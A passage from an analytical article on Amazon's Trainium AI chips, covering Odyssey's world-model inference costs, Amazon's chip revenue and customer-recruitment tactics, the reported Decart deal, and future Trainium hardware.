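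Trainium3 was also slower to start responding. In the fastest configurations, EconoTimes reports, nine out of ten requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300. Chen and colleagues agree that this delay needs work. It would matter less for Odyssey, because much of it is probably the time taken to process a very long request, and a player would wait for that at the start of a game and not at every frame. AgentX does not measure the delay between frames, which Odyssey's customers would notice most.

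SemiAnalysis was not entirely independent of Amazon in these tests. Amazon submitted the AgentX results, and Diamant and his colleagues taught the testers about the chip and helped validate their experiments. But the benchmark's code and data are public, so Nvidia's engineers can look for mistakes and try to improve their own results, while outsiders can't check Odyssey's figures in the same way.

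### The cost of turning on a lamp

For a robotics customer, the cost per finished task may be more useful than any of these percentages. Odyssey's demonstration with two robot arms and a lamp used an estimated 20 cents of inference. That covered a small amount of problem-solving as well as the basic movements. Song reports that one gripper could not get the plug the right way round, so it passed the plug to the other arm to turn.

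In June, Cameron had put the running cost of Odyssey's tools at $2 to $4 per user per hour. At those rates, 20 cents buys three to six minutes, a believable time for two slow robot arms to turn on a lamp. A robot that did such a task every three minutes would need $4 of inference an hour. That could be acceptable for a factory that runs its robots all day, but it is a lot for household tasks like turning on lamps.

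Cameron expects the cost to fall as Odyssey gets better at serving the model. Odyssey plans to make a model capable first, then make it cheap to run, and use the savings to train a larger model that can help train the next small one. If the 3.5-fold improvement applies to inference and Odyssey made its estimate before achieving it, the lamp would now cost about 6 cents. If the estimate already includes the improvement, further savings will have to come from elsewhere. The cost also depends on the number of predictions per task. A robot can use a world model to predict the outcome of an action before it moves, and comparing eight possible actions at every step could take up to eight times as much inference as considering one.

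## How Amazon wins AI startups to Trainium

Odyssey's inference costs depend partly on Amazon's prices, and Amazon can charge less for a chip it designs than for one it buys from Nvidia. But it first has to persuade AI labs to adapt their software to an unfamiliar chip. Investing in Odyssey is one of several ways it does this, most of which it tried earlier on much larger customers.

### Why Amazon wants outside users

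In Amazon's April 2026 letter, Jassy predicted that Trainium would eventually save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending. He also expected operating margins on inference to be several percentage points higher than with other companies' chips. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that its cash outflows had exceeded its inflows by $42.4 billion over the previous twelve months. A saving of $20 billion a year would cover almost half of that gap.

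Amazon can get some of these savings without persuading any lab to switch, because its Bedrock service already runs most of its inference on Trainium. Bedrock customers pay for a model's output and don't need to know which chip produced it.

Outside users also spread the cost of designing the chip over more units. If a new generation cost $2 billion to design (an invented figure), that would add $20,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 100,000, but only $500 in a run of four million.

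Outside users also test the software on models that Amazon's own engineers would not have built. Diamant told Amazon's writers that his team studies transformers, diffusion models and world models, and then designs general instructions that should suit all of them. Trying an unusual model is the only way to find out whether the instructions are general enough. The SemiAnalysis engineers found a couple of bugs in a couple of weeks, and a lab that trains on the chip for months would presumably find more.

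Finally, Amazon needs examples to show later buyers, particularly now that it plans to sell Trainium as well as rent it out. Buying chips is riskier than renting them by the hour, because a buyer can't just stop paying if they disappoint. Citing Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's saying "your margin is my opportunity," Xie and colleagues think Amazon has a strong case to make to such buyers, because other chip sellers' markups leave it so much room to undercut them.

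### The size of the chip business

Amazon reports its chip revenue as an annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Besides Trainium, the figure includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and, in 2026, Nitro, a card that handles networking and security in Amazon's servers.

| Results for | Run rate | Chips Amazon named |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over $10 billion | Trainium, Graviton |
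| First quarter of 2026 | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton, Nitro |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over $25 billion | Custom chips as a whole |

The business grew less between the first two rows than the apparent doubling suggests. Converge Digest (2026) reports that it grew by nearly 40% in the first quarter, which implies a starting point of at least $14 billion. The rest of the apparent growth probably comes from adding Nitro and from Amazon's habit of rounding down and reporting "over" a round number. *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) reports the second-quarter figure, which was equal to about 15% of AWS's sales at the time. Jassy has argued that the run rate understates the business, and that a separate company selling the same chips to AWS and others would have had $50 billion a year in revenue by the first quarter.

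The second-quarter run rate is the latest known. AWS's third-quarter sales were $46.0 billion, up 39% on the year before, and its operating income was $17.8 billion, according to results published on 29 October. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, reports from Amazon's call with investors that customers using Trainium and Graviton had saved more than $2 billion in the quarter, and that their commitments to spend on the two chips had grown more than 20-fold in a year.

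The savings figure allows a rough check on Amazon's advertising. At $25 billion a year, customers were paying about $6.25 billion a quarter. If they would otherwise have paid $2 billion more, they saved

2 ÷ (6.25 + 2) ≈ 24%.

This is crude, because it mixes two quarters and several kinds of chip, and Amazon chose what to compare its prices with. Still, Amazon claimed "nearly twice" the computing per dollar for Odyssey, which would be a saving of almost 50%. Even by Amazon's own numbers, Odyssey seems an unusually good case.

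The growth in commitments must come mostly from a few enormous contracts. Amazon had $225 billion of commitments for Trainium in the spring. If the total was still about that size in September, a 20-fold increase means it was around $11 billion a year earlier. Odyssey's whole funding round is about one seven-hundredth of $225 billion.

### How Amazon persuades them

Equity investment is Amazon's most expensive way to win startups and can also be the most profitable. After Amazon invested in Anthropic, the lab trained its models on Trainium. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on that investment, about 30 times Odyssey's entire funding round. Amazon also invested in Odyssey, which raises the same problem of circular funding.

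Amazon can also offer chips that other customers are waiting for, which can matter as much as a discount when capacity is short. By the time of its fourth-quarter results, Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which it described as fully subscribed. By spring, customers had reserved nearly all of the Trainium3 supply and a good part of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from general release. In July, Jassy said that Amazon would not have enough computing capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either, according to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

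Anthropic again got the most. Amazon built it a huge Trainium2 cluster called Project Rainier (CRN, *Amazon Q3 Results*, 2025). The claim that Odyssey got early access rests on Cameron's post, which was probably a draft. But Odyssey trained its next model on Trainium3 during a year when the chip was nearly sold out, so Amazon evidently supplied it with some.

Help from Amazon's engineers is harder to document, because companies rarely describe it in detail. SemiAnalysis's testers got some, and Odyssey announced that it would get some too. But Diamant said Odyssey needed very little. That is better advertising than a story about months of assistance would have been, because Amazon's best engineers can't help everyone and other start-ups want to know whether they can manage without them.

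Amazon also gives away computing. In November 2024 it announced Build on Trainium, a $110 million program for university research on the chips. Some students who learn to write Trainium kernels through it will later work at AI labs, where nearly everyone else learned on Nvidia's chips. Odyssey is not known to have received any credits or grants.

Bedrock may be the strongest attraction for labs that sell models to businesses. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that spending on Bedrock by the 500 largest US companies grew nearly sevenfold in a year. A lab whose model is on Bedrock can reach these companies through a supplier they already use. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models there, as does Poolside, a start-up whose models write software. Odyssey and Amazon have promised to sell together, but Amazon did not list Odyssey's models among those new to Bedrock in its third-quarter results.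 Bedrock was built to charge for text by the token, so it would need some changes before it could stream a world model's video.

Publicity is the best-documented method in Odyssey's case. Besides the June article and Cameron's keynote, Amazon (2026) named Odyssey among Trainium's users in its second-quarter results, which are written for investors. Odyssey has 55 employees, and its spending would be too small to notice in Amazon's accounts, so it is named because of what it does with the chip.

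### Large and small customers

Amazon's published cases differ in size by a factor of thousands, and they are not all evidence of the same thing.

| Customer | What it makes | Published use of Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude language models | Trains and runs models |
| OpenAI | GPT language models | Has committed to about 2 gigawatts of future capacity |
| Decart | Live video and interactive worlds | Trains models; reports four times the performance of "conventional chips" |
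| Poolside | Models that write software | Runs models through Bedrock |
| Neura Robotics | Robots | Has a "strategic partnership", with little detail |
| Splash Music | Tools for making music | Cut training costs by up to 50% |
| Odyssey | World models | Trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3 |

OpenAI's commitment to 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity would power about 1.3 million chips, assuming each needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking. That is nearly as many as the Trainium2 chips Amazon had installed by early 2026. By comparison, Odyssey trained its largest model of the spring on several hundred Nvidia chips. OpenAI's commitment is for future capacity, so it is evidence of OpenAI's confidence in Trainium, not of how well OpenAI's models run there.

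Anthropic is much stronger evidence, since it has trained and run leading models on Trainium. But a small lab can't assume its experience would be similar, because Anthropic has expert kernel engineers and spends enough that Amazon will fix any problems it has.

Poolside's presence on Bedrock doesn't necessarily show that its own engineers found Trainium easy to use, because Amazon operates Bedrock and can itself adapt a model to the chip. Splash Music trained its models on Trainium, which is closer to what Odyssey did, but the "up to 50%" figure is the best result, not the average. Amazon also didn't say which chips Splash Music or Decart had used for comparison.

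Odyssey therefore adds a type of customer that Amazon's list mostly lacked. It is small, its models are not language models, and its engineers apparently did most of the work themselves. Decart is the only other customer in the table that closely resembles it.

### Decart and the claim to be first

Decart's work on Trainium casts doubt on Cameron's claim that Odyssey was the first world model company to get "this level of support" from Amazon. The Israeli start-up is known for Lucy, which edits live video, and Oasis, which generates interactive virtual worlds and is a world model by any ordinary definition. Decart had published results from Trainium by June.

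So Odyssey was not the first developer of world models to use the chip. Cameron's claim could still be true if the "level of support" includes Amazon's investment, since no earlier Amazon stake in Decart is known, or if Cameron regards Decart as a video company that has also made a world model. Odyssey left the claim out of its press release, perhaps because it was open to dispute.

Amazon went much further with Decart, announcing on 23 November that it would buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack and hire the start-up's three founders, along with its researchers and engineers. *Amazon Buys Decart's AI Chip Optimization Tech in $7.5 Billion Deal* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the price to an anonymous source quoted by Bloomberg, and Amazon has not confirmed it. Regulators still have to clear the deal.

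The software makes AI models run faster and helps developers move them between chips. *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) reports that it supports Nvidia's GPUs and Google's chips as well as Trainium. Faisal describes this software, rather than Lucy or Oasis, as what Amazon wanted.

The price is about five times Odyssey's valuation in June. If the report is right, Amazon thinks making it easier to switch is worth a lot of money. One start-up's success can reassure other labs, but each still has to adapt its own models. Good software would reduce that work for all of them. It could also make leaving Trainium easier, because a tool that moves a model from Nvidia to Trainium can in principle move it back, unless Amazon stops supporting the other chips.

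Odyssey could benefit from the better software, but its chip supplier now employs people who built a competing world model. FTC staff raised a similar worry about cloud providers that can see their partners' confidential data. Nothing suggests that Amazon has misused Odyssey's information, but Odyssey now has more reason to care how its contract covers that information.

Some world model labs have chosen other suppliers. World Labs, which works on much the same problems as Odyssey, has used Nvidia's chips and is expanding on AMD's. Amazon's statement that start-ups building world models "are choosing AWS Trainium over other chips" is true of some, but it is based on two examples. Amazon invested in one of them and is buying much of the other.

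### AWS still buys from Nvidia

Amazon's own purchases, including the two million Nvidia GPUs that Garman plans to add over two years, also show that Trainium is not replacing Nvidia's chips. In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator of some kind about every 14 seconds. At that rate it would install

31.5 million seconds ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million

a year, or 4.5 million in two years. Nvidia's two million would be about 44% of them. The true share could be lower, because Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and will probably install chips faster. But it takes about two Trainium3 chips to match one of Nvidia's GB300s in 8-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's share of the new computing power could be well over half.

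AWS launched servers with Nvidia's newest chips, Vera Rubin, in the same keynote where it promoted Trainium4. Garman said they were two and a half times as fast as the GB300 generation at inference and nearly twice as fast at training, Haranas reports. Vera Rubin also beat Trainium3 on performance per dollar in SemiAnalysis's tests. An AWS customer who wants the best chip for a job may therefore choose Nvidia's, which Amazon also rents out.

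A lab that tries Trainium and dislikes it can go back to GPUs without leaving AWS, and Amazon keeps the customer while losing only the extra margin on its own chip. Losing the lab to a company such as Crusoe would be much worse for Amazon. That may be why Odyssey's announcement names AWS as its preferred provider but only includes Trainium in a list of chips.

### Trainium3SR, Trainium4 and sales outside AWS

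Amazon's newest hardware, Trainium3SR, would help Odyssey less than one would expect from the headline numbers. It pairs Trainium3 chips with a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor. When a language model answers a question, Trainium3 processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The SRAM chip then generates the answer one token at a time, which mostly requires fast memory. Dotson reports that Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. AWS opened Trainium3SR to a limited group of customers on 1 December.

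A world model that generates frames by diffusion has less to gain from faster memory. In the earlier example of a 14-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic for each step at 8 bits took about as long as reading the parameters. A well-written program does both at once, so faster memory would save almost nothing because the arithmetic would still take just as long. Faster memory could help more with attention over a long stored history, but Amazon has published no results for world models.

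Trainium4 is more promising, though its tenfold gain in computing performance applies to 4-bit arithmetic. Few labs train at that precision, and Odyssey probably trained at 16 bits when it reached 80% utilization, so its gain could be much smaller. The doubled memory is a more certain benefit. Doubling 144 gibibytes gives about 309 gigabytes, enough for one chip to hold the 224 gigabytes needed for a model like Odyssey-3 and its training data structures. Intermediate results would need additional space, but the program would have less to divide among chips. AWS expects the first Trainium4 systems in the second half of 2027 and says the chip will do twice as much work per unit of energy as Trainium3.

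Amazon also intends to start selling Trainium in late 2027 to companies that run their own data centres. Jassy first raised the possibility in July and confirmed it in October, saying that customers kept asking for it. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that he expects a business worth billions of dollars. *Amazon to Sell Trainium AI Chips Directly, Taking On Nvidia* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Amazon is testing the chips in data centres it did not build, to check that they work with other companies' networking equipment, and that it will sell complete systems first because most large buyers want something that works on delivery.

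Xie and colleagues write that the chip on sale will be Trainium3. If so, outside buyers could receive it just as AWS's own customers start moving to Trainium4. Amazon has not announced prices, buyers or specifications, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026).

Odyssey's Trainium kernels are one form of lock-in to AWS, but if Amazon sold Trainium systems to another cloud company, Odyssey could run its kernels there. A large robotics customer might also buy a system and run Odyssey's models near its factories, which would shorten network delays.

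### What a 55-person lab is worth to Amazon

Odyssey matters little to AWS as a source of revenue. Even if it spent its entire $310 million at AWS over three years, it would pay about $103 million a year. At its annual run rate of $184 billion, AWS takes in that much in about five hours.

Odyssey could be worth several times more to Amazon as a demonstration than as a customer, although this is impossible to measure. For example, a robotics company might be considering a contract worth $1 billion a year. If Odyssey's example raised the chance of the company choosing Trainium by 20 percentage points (both numbers are invented), Amazon's expected revenue would rise by $200 million a year, about twice the most that Odyssey itself could spend.

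Amazon has reason to recruit start-ups to Trainium even though it can't supply the customers it already has, and persuading another one to want Trainium3 in 2026 mostly makes the queue longer. It has to plan for the years after the shortage, when it will have far more chips to place and will be competing with Nvidia for buyers outside its own cloud. It also has reason to avoid depending on two language model companies for most of its Trainium orders. If either cut back, Amazon would need other users for an enormous number of chips, and it would help if those users already knew that the chips could run more than chatbots.

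A buyer with $1 billion to spend would test Trainium on its own models before signing a contract. Odyssey would help Amazon by getting Trainium onto the list of chips worth testing. It would help more if it published the precision, baseline and number of chips behind its results, because engineers at a robotics company will ask for those first.
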